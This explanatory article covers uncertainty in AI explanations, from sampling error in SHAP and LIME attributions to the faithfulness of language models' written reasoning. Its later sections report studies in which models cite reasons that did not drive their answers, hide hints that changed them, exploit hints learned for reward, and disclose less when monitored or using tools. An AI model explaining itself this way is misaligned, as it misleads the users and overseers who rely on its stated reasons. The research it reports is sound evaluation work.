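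Such phrases were only weakly associated with what users did next. Relative to accepting, checking was 18% more common after an answer that mentioned an authority, and challenging was 7% more common. After an answer with words of doubt, such as "may be", the increases were 10% and 4%. In technical conversations, words of doubt were associated with slightly more checking but less challenging. These differences should have been larger if users treated a hedge as a strong reason to verify the answer. But models presumably hedge more on difficult questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

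Users questioned reasoning models somewhat more than other models. In shared ChatGPT conversations, 37.6% of replies to a reasoning model checked or challenged it, compared with 32.5% for other models. After adjusting for differences such as topic, the odds of such a reply were about 31% higher for reasoning models. But people may bring harder problems to reasoning models, and Biswas and Lin treat this result as descriptive.

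The records don't show which answers were correct, so neither the 28.7% nor the remaining 71% of replies can be used to measure over-trust. If a model were right 90% of the time, a user who could perfectly identify its errors would question only 10% of its answers. The 28.7% could come from people who doubt too much, doubt too little or doubt the wrong things.

The records also don't show most of what careful users do. Someone who confirmed the answer with a search engine and carried on would count as accepting it. The analysis includes only answers that received a reply, so it leaves out anyone who lost faith in the model and closed the window, as well as anyone who copied a false answer into a report and never came back.

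The model's labels add further uncertainty. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. The review didn't measure how many questions and objections the model had mislabelled as something else. Publicly shared chats are also an unusual sample, since people are more likely to share conversations that went remarkably well or badly.

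## How uncertain a feature attribution is

Programs often estimate the bars on the loan officer's chart from random draws, because the exact calculation is often too slow. A second run can therefore produce a different chart, even though the bars look like measurements. For SHAP, the exact calculation covers every possible combination of inputs, which means 8 combinations for three inputs and more than a million for 20. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), describes the problem as NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an exact method that stays fast for every model. Fast exact methods exist for some types of model, such as decision trees.

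Random draws are only one reason a bar might be inaccurate. Running the program for longer reduces that error, but other errors stay the same size.

### How Shapley sampling produces a bar

SHAP divides credit among inputs by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which shares out a payoff among players who cooperate. An input's share is the average change in the model's score when the program reveals that input, over all the orders in which it could reveal them. Shapley sampling tries a limited number of orders at random. To estimate the effect of the applicant's £4,000 balance, the program would do the following:

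1. It puts the inputs in a random order, such as income, balance, age.
2. It picks a past applicant at random to fill in whatever it hasn't yet revealed. Say he was 45 and had £20,000.
3. It scores a mixture of the two people, with her income and his balance and age. Say the model returns 58%.
4. It swaps his balance for hers and scores the mixture again. Say the model now returns 41%.
5. It records the difference, −17 points, as one draw.

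Another order and another past applicant might give −6 or −25. The estimate is the average of the draws, as Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, set out:

attribution ≈ (draw 1 + draw 2 + … + draw n) ÷ n

The estimate is unbiased, which means that over many runs it would average out to the exact Shapley value. A single run will miss by some amount, and the standard error gives the typical size of the miss:

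standard error = √(variance of one draw ÷ n)

Two runs give different results because they randomly draw different orders and different past applicants. Quadrupling the number of draws halves the standard error. KernelSHAP, a more efficient method, estimates the attributions of all the inputs together by regression, but it also relies on random draws.

### How LIME produces a bar

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses a simple formula to approximate how the model scores applicants similar to a given one. It generates many made-up applicants by randomly changing her details, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to the made-up applicants who most resemble her. The formula usually includes only a few inputs, and their coefficients become the bars. A different batch of made-up applicants produces a somewhat different formula,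 which may even include different inputs.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on the same cases. For one test, they built data in which three of eight inputs mattered, with a different three in each of several regions. The inputs that LIME selected varied from run to run. In some regions, it also favoured inputs that marked the boundaries between regions over the ones that mattered inside. In one such region, LIME selected the right three when the researchers had it generate cases much closer to the one being explained. Generating more cases at the old distance wouldn't have helped.

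Some explanations were stable. For one newsgroup post, LIME picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. It also consistently chose the same five inputs for a model trained on COMPAS, a set of records about American criminal defendants and their risk scores. A user who sees only one run can't tell whether the explanation is stable.

### How many draws it takes to rank two inputs

Most people read a chart for its ranking, so the program needs enough draws to put the bars in the right order. Suppose that another applicant's balance lowered his score by 0.12 (12 percentage points) and his income lowered it by 0.10, and that a single draw has a variance of 0.04 for each input. A typical draw is then 0.2 away from the average, ten times the gap between the two bars. Goldwasser and Hooker give a formula for the number of draws that would separate them:

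draws per input = (1.96 ÷ gap)² × (variance of first input + variance of second input)

= (1.96 ÷ 0.02)² × (0.04 + 0.04) ≈ 769

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, meaning a test would wrongly identify a leader at most 5% of the time. If the gap were 0.01, the program would need four times as many draws.

The formula assumes that the draws for the two inputs are independent, that the averages follow a bell curve, that the variances are known and that the runner-up is the leader's closest rival. It also treats the estimated gap as the true one. Even if the true gap is 0.02, a new run with 769 draws per input will reach the 5% level only about half the time, because half of all runs will show a smaller gap. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a small buffer, such as 10% more draws, but this raises the chance only to about 54%. An 80% chance would take roughly 1,570 draws.

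Checking by eye whether two intervals overlap is a stricter test than testing the difference between the two attributions directly. With 769 draws, the 95% intervals would run from about 0.106 to 0.134 for the balance and from 0.086 to 0.114 for income. These intervals overlap, although a test of the difference would barely distinguish the two attributions. The intervals would stop overlapping only at about 1,540 draws.

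The top-ranked input may have come first by luck, so a test of its rank must allow for that. Goldwasser and Hooker used such a test on the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan applications with 20 inputs each. They trained a neural network to classify the applications and explained its output for 30 of them. At the 5% significance level, they could not verify the top-ranked input for over a quarter of those 30. The median number of ranks they could verify was one, and the highest was six.

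An unverified top ranking isn't necessarily wrong. The program may have needed more draws, or two inputs may have been nearly tied, in which case it hardly matters which comes first. But an officer who sees a plain chart couldn't tell that the top two bars could swap places in the next run.

If the program keeps drawing until the leader is clear and tests the ranking after every batch, the error rate rises above 5%, because each test is another chance to mistake random variation for a real lead. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that avoid this. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid no matter when the program stops. When StableSHAP can't separate two inputs, it discards their draws, uses the sample-size formula to choose a larger number, and estimates both again. On five datasets, the error rates stayed within the chosen limit when the algorithms produced a ranking, but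 SPRT-SHAP often ran out of draws before it could order the top five inputs.

### The intervals of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, added intervals to both LIME and KernelSHAP. Their versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, start from a statistical model of the scores:

y = φ·z + ε, where ε ~ Normal(0, σ² ÷ π(z))

Here z describes an invented applicant and y is the score the bank's model gives her. The weights φ are the explanation, and φ·z is the score the explanation predicts. The error ε is the difference between the two scores. The closeness π(z) is larger for invented applicants who resemble the real one, so the formula has to fit their scores more accurately.

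The method begins with deliberately vague assumptions about φ and σ², then updates them with the scores of the invented applicants. The average of the updated weights equals the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP result, as long as the program measures closeness in the same way, so the bars themselves don't change. The user gets two additional pieces of information:

- Feature importance uncertainty is a range around each bar. A 95% range has a 95% probability of containing the weight, given the assumptions.
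- Error uncertainty describes how badly the linear formula fits the model in this neighbourhood.

Slack and colleagues show that the variance of each weight is roughly inversely proportional to the number of draws, so the range shrinks toward zero as the number of draws grows. The error term instead settles at the misfit, the difference between the model and the best linear approximation of it.

The misfit can be large. Suppose a bank's model looks only at the account balance and gives a score of 40% to anyone with less than £5,000 and 60% to everyone else. LIME generates balances spread evenly between £0 and £10,000, and we assume it weights them equally to keep the arithmetic simple. The best straight line rises from 35% at £0 to 65% at £10,000, or 3 points for each £1,000. More draws narrow the range around that slope, but they don't reduce the line's typical error of 5 points. For an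 applicant with £4,000, the line gives a score of 47% when the model gives 40%, and another £1,000 would raise her real score by 20 points rather than 3.

Slack and colleagues tested how often the 95% ranges from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP contained a feature's "true" weight, which they estimated by running the same kind of calculation with 10,000 draws. With only 100 draws, BayesLIME's ranges contained that weight between 91% and 97% of the time, depending on the data, and BayesSHAP's between 88% and 98% of the time. The ranges therefore predict well what weights the calculation would give with many more draws, but the test can't show whether those weights describe the model faithfully.

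The ranges can still keep users from drawing conclusions too early. In an example from the COMPAS data, the ranges overlapped after 100 draws, so it was unclear which input mattered most. After 2,000 draws, the defendant being female clearly mattered most. Slack and colleagues also derived a formula for how many more draws an explanation needs to reach a chosen precision. For images of the handwritten digit 4, that number varied from about 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. A program that uses the same number of draws for everyone will therefore give some users much less precise charts than others.

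### Sources of uncertainty that more draws leave untouched

Explanation uncertainty covers all the ways in which a bar could be off, and only one of them depends on the number of draws.

| Source | What could change the bar | Do more draws help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Another run of the same program | Yes |
| Misfit | A more flexible form of explanation | No |
| Settings | Another way of filling in unknown inputs, or another sampling distance | No |
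| Model uncertainty | Training the model on other data | No |
| Noisy inputs | A small error in the applicant's details | No |
| Choice of method | Using LIME instead of SHAP, for example | No |

*φ-Table* (2025) lists similar sources of uncertainty, along with the sample of cases that a researcher chooses to explain. Few methods measure more than one or two of these sources.

The settings matter even when a program calculates Shapley values exactly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of filling in the inputs that the program hasn't revealed. The interventional way takes them from other people regardless of the inputs already revealed, as in the steps above. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model wasn't trained on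 such people, yet its scores for them are used to calculate the bars. The paper cites research in which a discriminatory model behaved differently on these unrealistic cases, so that its explanations made it look fair.

The conditional way uses only values that fit the known inputs. It avoids impossible applicants, but it can give credit to an unused input because that input is related to one the model uses. This helps an auditor who suspects that a postcode is standing in for race, but it misleads a programmer who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

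With the conditional method, even a redundant column can change the ranking. Suppose an applicant's balance lowers the expected score by 20 points on its own, but by only 8 if the program already has her income. Her income lowers it by 16 points on its own, but by only 4 if the program already has her balance. Averaging over the two possible orders gives −14 for the balance and −10 for income. Suppose the bank's file also lists her monthly pay, which contains the same information as her annual income. By the formulas of Kumar and colleagues, the balance now gets −12 and each income column gets −6. The total is still −24 and every prediction is the same, but the balance, which was ahead of income, now ties with the two income columns combined.

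### When the bank trains its model again

If a bank had trained its model on a different sample of past loans, the model would be slightly different, and its chart for the same applicant might be too. Whether this makes the original chart uncertain depends on what the loan officer wants to learn from it. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, distinguish between auditing a model and learning about the world. If the officer asks why this model recommended refusal, she needs an explanation of this model, and what another model would have done doesn't matter. But if she takes the chart as evidence of what makes people repay, she needs to know whether equally good models would produce similar charts.

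Marx and colleagues address the second question with explanation intervals. These are ranges designed to contain, with a chosen probability, the explanation of the best possible model, which nobody has. The obvious approach would be to retrain the model many times and report the range of explanations. They compared this with three methods of their own:

- The frequentist method considers every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and reports the most extreme explanations among them.
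- The Bayesian method draws models at random from those that are plausible given the data and some prior assumptions, and reports the middle 95% of their explanations.
- The conformal method rehearses the problem. It invents a true model, generates data from it, trains a new model on the data and records how far the new explanation is from the true one. After many rehearsals, it makes the interval wide enough to cover 95% of these errors.

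The researchers tested all four on simulated data, where they knew the true explanation, and aimed for intervals that contained it 95% of the time. Each dataset had 100 examples and three inputs, two of them almost identical.

| Method | Contained the true explanation | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

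Repeated retraining failed about half the time because the retrained models tended to make the same mistake. In an example where only one of the two similar inputs mattered, they consistently gave it too little importance, presumably because they assigned some of its importance to the other. The estimates were similar across models, so the range was narrow, but it was too low.

The better intervals have drawbacks. The frequentist ones were about four times as wide as the others, which may leave a user unable to conclude anything. The Bayesian method depends on its prior assumptions, and when the true models had a different average from the one it assumed, its intervals contained the right answer only 75% of the time. The conformal intervals contained it 99% of the time in the same test. On real data, the conformal method identified engine displacement, horsepower and weight as important for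 predicting a car's fuel economy, but it could not meaningfully rank the inputs for a protein dataset.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, measure a smaller part of model uncertainty, with much less computation than retraining. A decision tree sorts people into groups and scores each group by its past results. If 20 out of 60 people in a group repaid, the score is 33%, and adding one person whose outcome is unknown would keep it between 33% and 34%. If only 2 out of 6 repaid, adding that person could move the score to between 29% and 43%. Zhu and colleagues calculate how far adding a few such people could move each attribution in the worst case. They keep the rules that sort people into groups fixed, so their intervals leave out the possibility that new data would produce a different tree.

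One example of the method uses a public dataset of 768 patients and a woman whom a decision tree classified as not diabetic. Adding just two unknown patients produced these intervals for the size of each attribution.

| Input | Attribution | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| BMI | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

Glucose and BMI both clearly mattered more than age, but the intervals for glucose and BMI overlap. Zhu and colleagues interpret the overlap as uncertainty about which of the two mattered more, but warn that this comparison can mislead because the lowest value for glucose and the highest for BMI may require the two extra patients to be in different groups at the same time, which is impossible. The researchers recommend calculating the difference between the two inputs directly, but leave a detailed study of this for later.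 When they averaged over the possible placements of the extra patients instead of assuming the worst case, glucose stayed ahead of BMI.

Other recent methods answer broader questions than the loan officer's. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops confidence intervals for how much an input matters on average across a population. The paper says such intervals were previously unavailable, although Marx and colleagues had already constructed intervals for average absolute Shapley values under different assumptions. *φ-Table* adds standard errors and confidence intervals to a summary of a model's overall behaviour. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives intervals that vary from case to case, but for whole types of input, such as images or text, rather than single facts such as income. It also notes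 that most research still treats Shapley values as fixed quantities.

### When explanation methods disagree

A bank that avoided all of these problems could still get a different chart by choosing another method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described two explanations of a loan denial in which the same bankruptcy contributed to the denial in one and counted against it in the other.

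The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and in which direction they affected the prediction, so Krishna and colleagues built measures of these. Feature agreement is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that are in the same position. If one chart lists balance, income and age, and another lists income, balance and occupation, their feature agreement is two-thirds and their rank agreement is zero.

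They then compared six methods on four datasets. For methods that use random draws, they either kept drawing until the results settled or used far more draws than usual, so sampling uncertainty can explain little of the disagreement they found. Disagreement was worst for news articles, where rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 10% for most pairs of methods. It was stronger for the German Credit data than for COMPAS, perhaps because German Credit has 20 inputs and COMPAS only seven. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top regions, but among methods that score each pixel by how strongly the output responds to it, one pair of rankings had a correlation of almost zero.

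Two attribution methods can disagree even when both describe the model correctly. Suppose a model gives 2 points for each £1,000 of income and 5 points for each year at the same address, and an applicant earns £30,000 and moved in three years ago. A method that reports how fast the score rises with each input will rank the address first, with 5 against 2. A method that multiplies this rate by the applicant's own figures will rank income first, with 60 points against 15. An interval spanning the two answers would be meaningless because the methods estimate different quantities.

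Users need to know which question a chart answers, but even specialists struggle to tell. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP about two-thirds of the time. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such conflicts, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

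*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This might make models easier to describe, but agreement alone wouldn't show that the explanations were faithful, since two methods can make the same mistake.

### Adding retraining to the two bars

The applicant whose bars were 0.12 and 0.10 shows how much the number of draws matters once there is a second source of uncertainty. Suppose that training the model on other past loans would typically move the difference between the bars by 0.05, measured as one standard deviation. If this movement is unrelated to the sampling error, the two combine as follows:

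total uncertainty = √(sampling error² + retraining error²)

| Draws per input | Standard error of the difference, sampling only | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.057 |
| 769 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.0028 | 0.050 |

Increasing the draws from 100 to 10,000 cuts the sampling error by 90% but the total error by only about 13%. At 10,000 draws, the balance's lead of 0.02 over income is seven times its sampling error, so the program has almost certainly ranked the two inputs correctly for this model. When variation from retraining is included, the lead is less than half its standard error. If the differences across retrained models follow a bell curve centred on 0.02, income would rank ahead of the balance in about a third of them.

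The 0.05 is invented, and a real bank would have to measure it. The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent and have the same variance for both inputs, and it leaves out noisy inputs, misfit and the choice of method. Its most doubtful assumption is that the retrained models are right on average, because they weren't in Marx's example with two nearly identical inputs.

The larger figure applies only to some readers of the chart. An auditor who wants to know how the current model ranked the two inputs can ignore retraining, and 10,000 draws would be enough to answer that question. An applicant deciding whether to save more or earn more before the bank updates its model would learn little more from 10,000 draws than from 100.

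## How uncertain a written explanation is

A bar on the loan officer's chart can have a standard error because it estimates a number, but the sentence "her savings are too low" doesn't estimate a number, and nobody can calculate the exact sentence it should match. Researchers have instead asked models how sure they are of their explanations and checked how much an explanation changes when the model answers again. They have also changed facts in the question to see whether the answer depends on them, which is the only one of the three methods that tests whether an explanation is faithful.

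### Asking the model how sure it is

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, first tried the simplest method, asking the model how confident it was in its explanation. They gave three OpenAI models (InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) arithmetic problems and common-sense questions. Each model had to explain its answer, either by scoring the importance of each word in the question or by working step by step, and give a confidence from 0 to 100%. They told the models that 80% meant being 80% certain that the scores or reasoning were correct.

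Stated confidence averaged 94.46% across five datasets and was often exactly 100%. Because it hardly varies, users can't use it to judge which explanations to doubt. In one example from the paper, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the model correctly answers that Steven has 28. Its explanation, given with 100% confidence, assigns all the importance to "Jake", "Steven" and "peaches" and none to "11", "17" or "fewer".

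These models are old, but the problem of matching words to probabilities remains. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models explain likelihoods and uncertainty in plain language. The models were generally consistent but miscalibrated, and did worse when they had to express uncertainty. According to the paper, giving the model a proper statistical estimate doesn't fix this. So if a bank calculates an interval and has a language model describe it, the description could still misstate the interval's width.

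### Asking the question again

Tanneru and colleagues also measured how much explanations changed between attempts. In one version, InstructGPT wrote ten paraphrases of each question, such as "How many peaches does Steven possess?", and the model explained its answer to each. In the other, the model answered the same question five times with its word choice made more random. They used 100 questions from each dataset.

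For explanations that scored words, the researchers counted how many of the top three words kept their position. For step-by-step explanations, they used a language program to judge whether each step had a match in the other explanation:

agreement = (steps in A with a match in B + steps in B with a match in A) ÷ (steps in A + steps in B)

If A has three steps and B has the same three plus one more, their agreement is (3 + 3) ÷ 7, or 86%. The consistency score is the average agreement with the original explanation.

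Tanneru and colleagues report that explanations were more consistent when the answer was correct, but their significance tests for step-by-step explanations offer little support for this. None of the ten comparisons was significant for GPT-3.5, and only four of ten were for InstructGPT, all of them on arithmetic.

Their more important claim is that consistent explanations are also more faithful. To test the word scores, they replaced important words with synonyms and checked whether the synonyms took the same places in the new ranking. But a model that always lists the same kinds of words would pass this test even if its answer didn't depend on them, so the test is close to a second measure of consistency. For step-by-step explanations, they cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model already gave its final answer, which would suggest that the later steps didn't matter. This gives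 only five data points, one per dataset, and four of them fit the pattern.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (2025) notes that no earlier work gave valid statistical guarantees for written explanations, and proposes a method to provide them. Any such guarantee depends on the standard used to judge an explanation, so a user would still need to know whether that standard was faithfulness or something easier to measure.

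### Changing the question to see what mattered

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) was one of the first papers to show that a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations didn't mention it.

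Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk*, give an example inspired by that work. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time, citing the candidates' age, skills and personal traits but never their gender. They then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If the stated reasons had been the real ones, GPT-3.5 should still have preferred the younger candidate, who was now a man. Instead it chose the woman 70% of the time, and again never mentioned gender.

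*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. The nursing explanations were incomplete. Catching an unsound explanation requires changing the facts it cites.

### The same reason in 18 of 20 samples

Suppose the bank's language model recommends refusing the 32-year-old applicant with £4,000 in savings. The loan officer runs the same file 20 times. The model recommends refusal every time, and in 18 of the 20 explanations the reason is her low savings. The officer then edits the file and runs each new version 20 times.

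| Version of the file | Refusals out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original | 20 |
| Savings removed | 20 |
| Savings raised to £40,000 | 20 |
| Savings still £4,000, age changed to 45 | 3 |

The explanation is stable but wrong. The model still refused her when she had £40,000 in savings, and it usually approved a 45-year-old with her original £4,000, so low savings were neither necessary nor sufficient for a refusal. A model could produce this pattern if it had learned that people often cite low savings when refusing a loan, and gave that reason regardless of what caused its answer.

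Removing the savings figure would not have been enough to show this, because a missing figure could itself be grounds for refusal. Also, if low savings and low income were each sufficient for refusal, removing either one would not change the decision, even though the model used both. The officer would have to change them together.

More samples of the original file wouldn't expose the error. If the model gives this reason in 18 of 20 samples, a 95% interval for how often it does so runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of that frequency, but it doesn't show whether the reason is true.

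GPT-4o did something similar in one of Matton's tests. The question described two men helping at a bake sale, a low-income man who was asking for help with measurements and a rich man who was checking the oven. The model had to say who was "generally incompetent" or choose "undetermined". GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined".

| Fact in the question | Effect on GPT-4o's answers | Share of explanations citing it |
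|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The effect measures how far the model's answers shift when the fact changes, with zero meaning no shift. When the question left out the men's wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the model to avoid judging people when a question mentions their social group. Avoiding such judgments may be good, but the model's explanations attributed the answer to the ambiguity of what the men were doing.

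Matton and colleagues score a model by the correlation between how much each fact matters and how often the model's explanations cite it. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The brackets contain 90% intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
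| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

These intervals are the closest this research comes to showing how uncertain a written explanation is, but they describe a model's explanations for a type of question, not a single explanation. They also overlap too much to rank the models. For the bake sale question alone, GPT-4o scored −0.34, with a wide interval from −0.92 to 0.28, even though the researchers collected 50 responses to each version of the question.

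*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) compared consistency with faithfulness. Six models answered 150 medical exam questions and cited clinical concepts as the basis for each answer. The researchers then removed those concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

| Model | Similarity of reasoning across 10 runs | Runs giving the same answer | Removals that changed the answer |
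|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.88 | 91% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.84 | 96% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 92% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.83 | 83% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.79 | 73% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.66 | 92% | 33% |

The concepts MiniMax cited mattered least, even though its reasoning was some of the most stable. The DeepSeek model's cited concepts mattered most often, but its wording also varied the most. A system that used consistency to decide which explanations to display would wrongly favor MiniMax's over the DeepSeek model's.

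But the last column is a rough measure. OpenBioLLM gave something other than its usual answer in about 27% of runs even when nothing had been removed, so chance could account for all of its 28%. In the paper's worked example, DiGeorge syndrome counted as one of the concepts driving the answer. It was the model's own diagnosis and doesn't appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. Bolla and colleagues also report that cited concepts mattered less when a model's answers were correct or consistent. Some of that pattern would arise because models' answers vary more on questions that are hard for them.

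### How often a reasoning trace admits to a hint

Researchers can't change every fact that might have influenced an answer, so many add one and check whether the explanation mentions it. Chen and others at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the reasoning traces whenever a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When a model had learned in training to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

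Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. For example, one hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was that the automatic grading system expected it. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each trace relied on the hint, and also used a more lenient method that combined a search for telltale phrases with a panel of three other models.

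| Model | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
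| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

Two methods of measuring faithfulness rank Qwen3.5-27B first and seventh on the same traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, attributes the gap to what each method counts. A trace may mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The lenient method accepts the mention, while Claude, the judge in the other method, looks for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer. For professor hints, 883 traces passed only the lenient method and two passed only Claude's.

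DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% to 75% is therefore not evidence that it became more honest. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging differed and the model may have changed. Acknowledgment also varied with the kind of hint. As judge, Claude found acknowledgments in the traces for 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. The earlier-conversation hint changed the answer in only about one case in nine, so a larger share of those switches may have happened by chance, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

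Most users don't see full traces, and final answers disclosed much less. In a rougher keyword count, 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognized. "Suppressing" may be too strong a word, since a short answer leaves out most of the trace anyway, but either way the user doesn't learn that the model recognized the hint.

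Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, studied newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They planted signs of a user's preferences. For instance, an assistant might find signs of conservative views while searching the user's email, then answer a question about a county vote on resettling refugees. When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning trace contained a decision to tailor the answer to that preference.

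All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. Some answers would have matched the preference by coincidence, so a trace that left it out wasn't always omitting an influence. Still, the results suggest that tests with an obvious hint in the question overstate how much a trace discloses when a model gathers its own information.

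### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Hint tests also become less useful as models stop falling for hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on medical, business and ethical questions, with five models as observers, some of them also among the 18. Each observer predicted the answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

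gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, their errors fall by 0.09 ÷ 0.30, a gain of 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is the best evidence that a model's explanations contain information about how it decides.

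All five observers predicted wrongly after reading 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations, 7.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's, compared with about 15% of the smallest model's. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

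These three models already have successors, and observers that are language models may read an explanation differently from people. But the test measures whether the reason given for one applicant will hold for the next, which the loan officer would want to know.

### What a bank could tell its loan officer

The methods support different statements, at very different costs.

| Check | Work involved | Supported statement | Statement that goes too far |
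|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One more line in the instructions | None about faithfulness | "This explanation is 95% certain." |
| Repeating the question | 20 runs for each file | "The model gave this reason in 18 of 20 runs." | "There is a 90% chance that this was the reason." |
| Changing five cited facts | 120 runs for each file, at 20 per version | "Raising her savings to £40,000 didn't change the recommendation." | "The model ignores savings." |
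| Planted hints | About 3,500 runs for each model | "In tests, this model's traces left out a quarter of the hints that changed its answer." | "This explanation is 75% likely to be faithful." |
| Predicting similar cases | 70,000 predictions for each model in Mayne's study | "This model's explanations usually help to predict its answers, but some are badly misleading." | "This explanation will hold for the next applicant." |

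A hint rate can't be converted into a probability for a single explanation because it covers only cases in which a planted hint changed the answer. A trace that cites the hint may still be wrong about everything else. A bank can use the rate to choose between models, provided they were all judged by the same method. Judging is cheap. Young paid $48.99 for Claude's verdicts on all 10,276 traces, or about half a cent each, not counting the cost of running the 12 models.

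Changing the facts is the only check in the table that shows what influenced the decision on a particular file, but the number of runs grows quickly. For each of the three facts in the bake sale question, Matton and colleagues tested one version with the fact removed and one with it replaced. With the original, that made seven versions and 350 responses for one question. The altered versions also have to make sense, and GPT-4o, which they used to write them, sometimes made errors.

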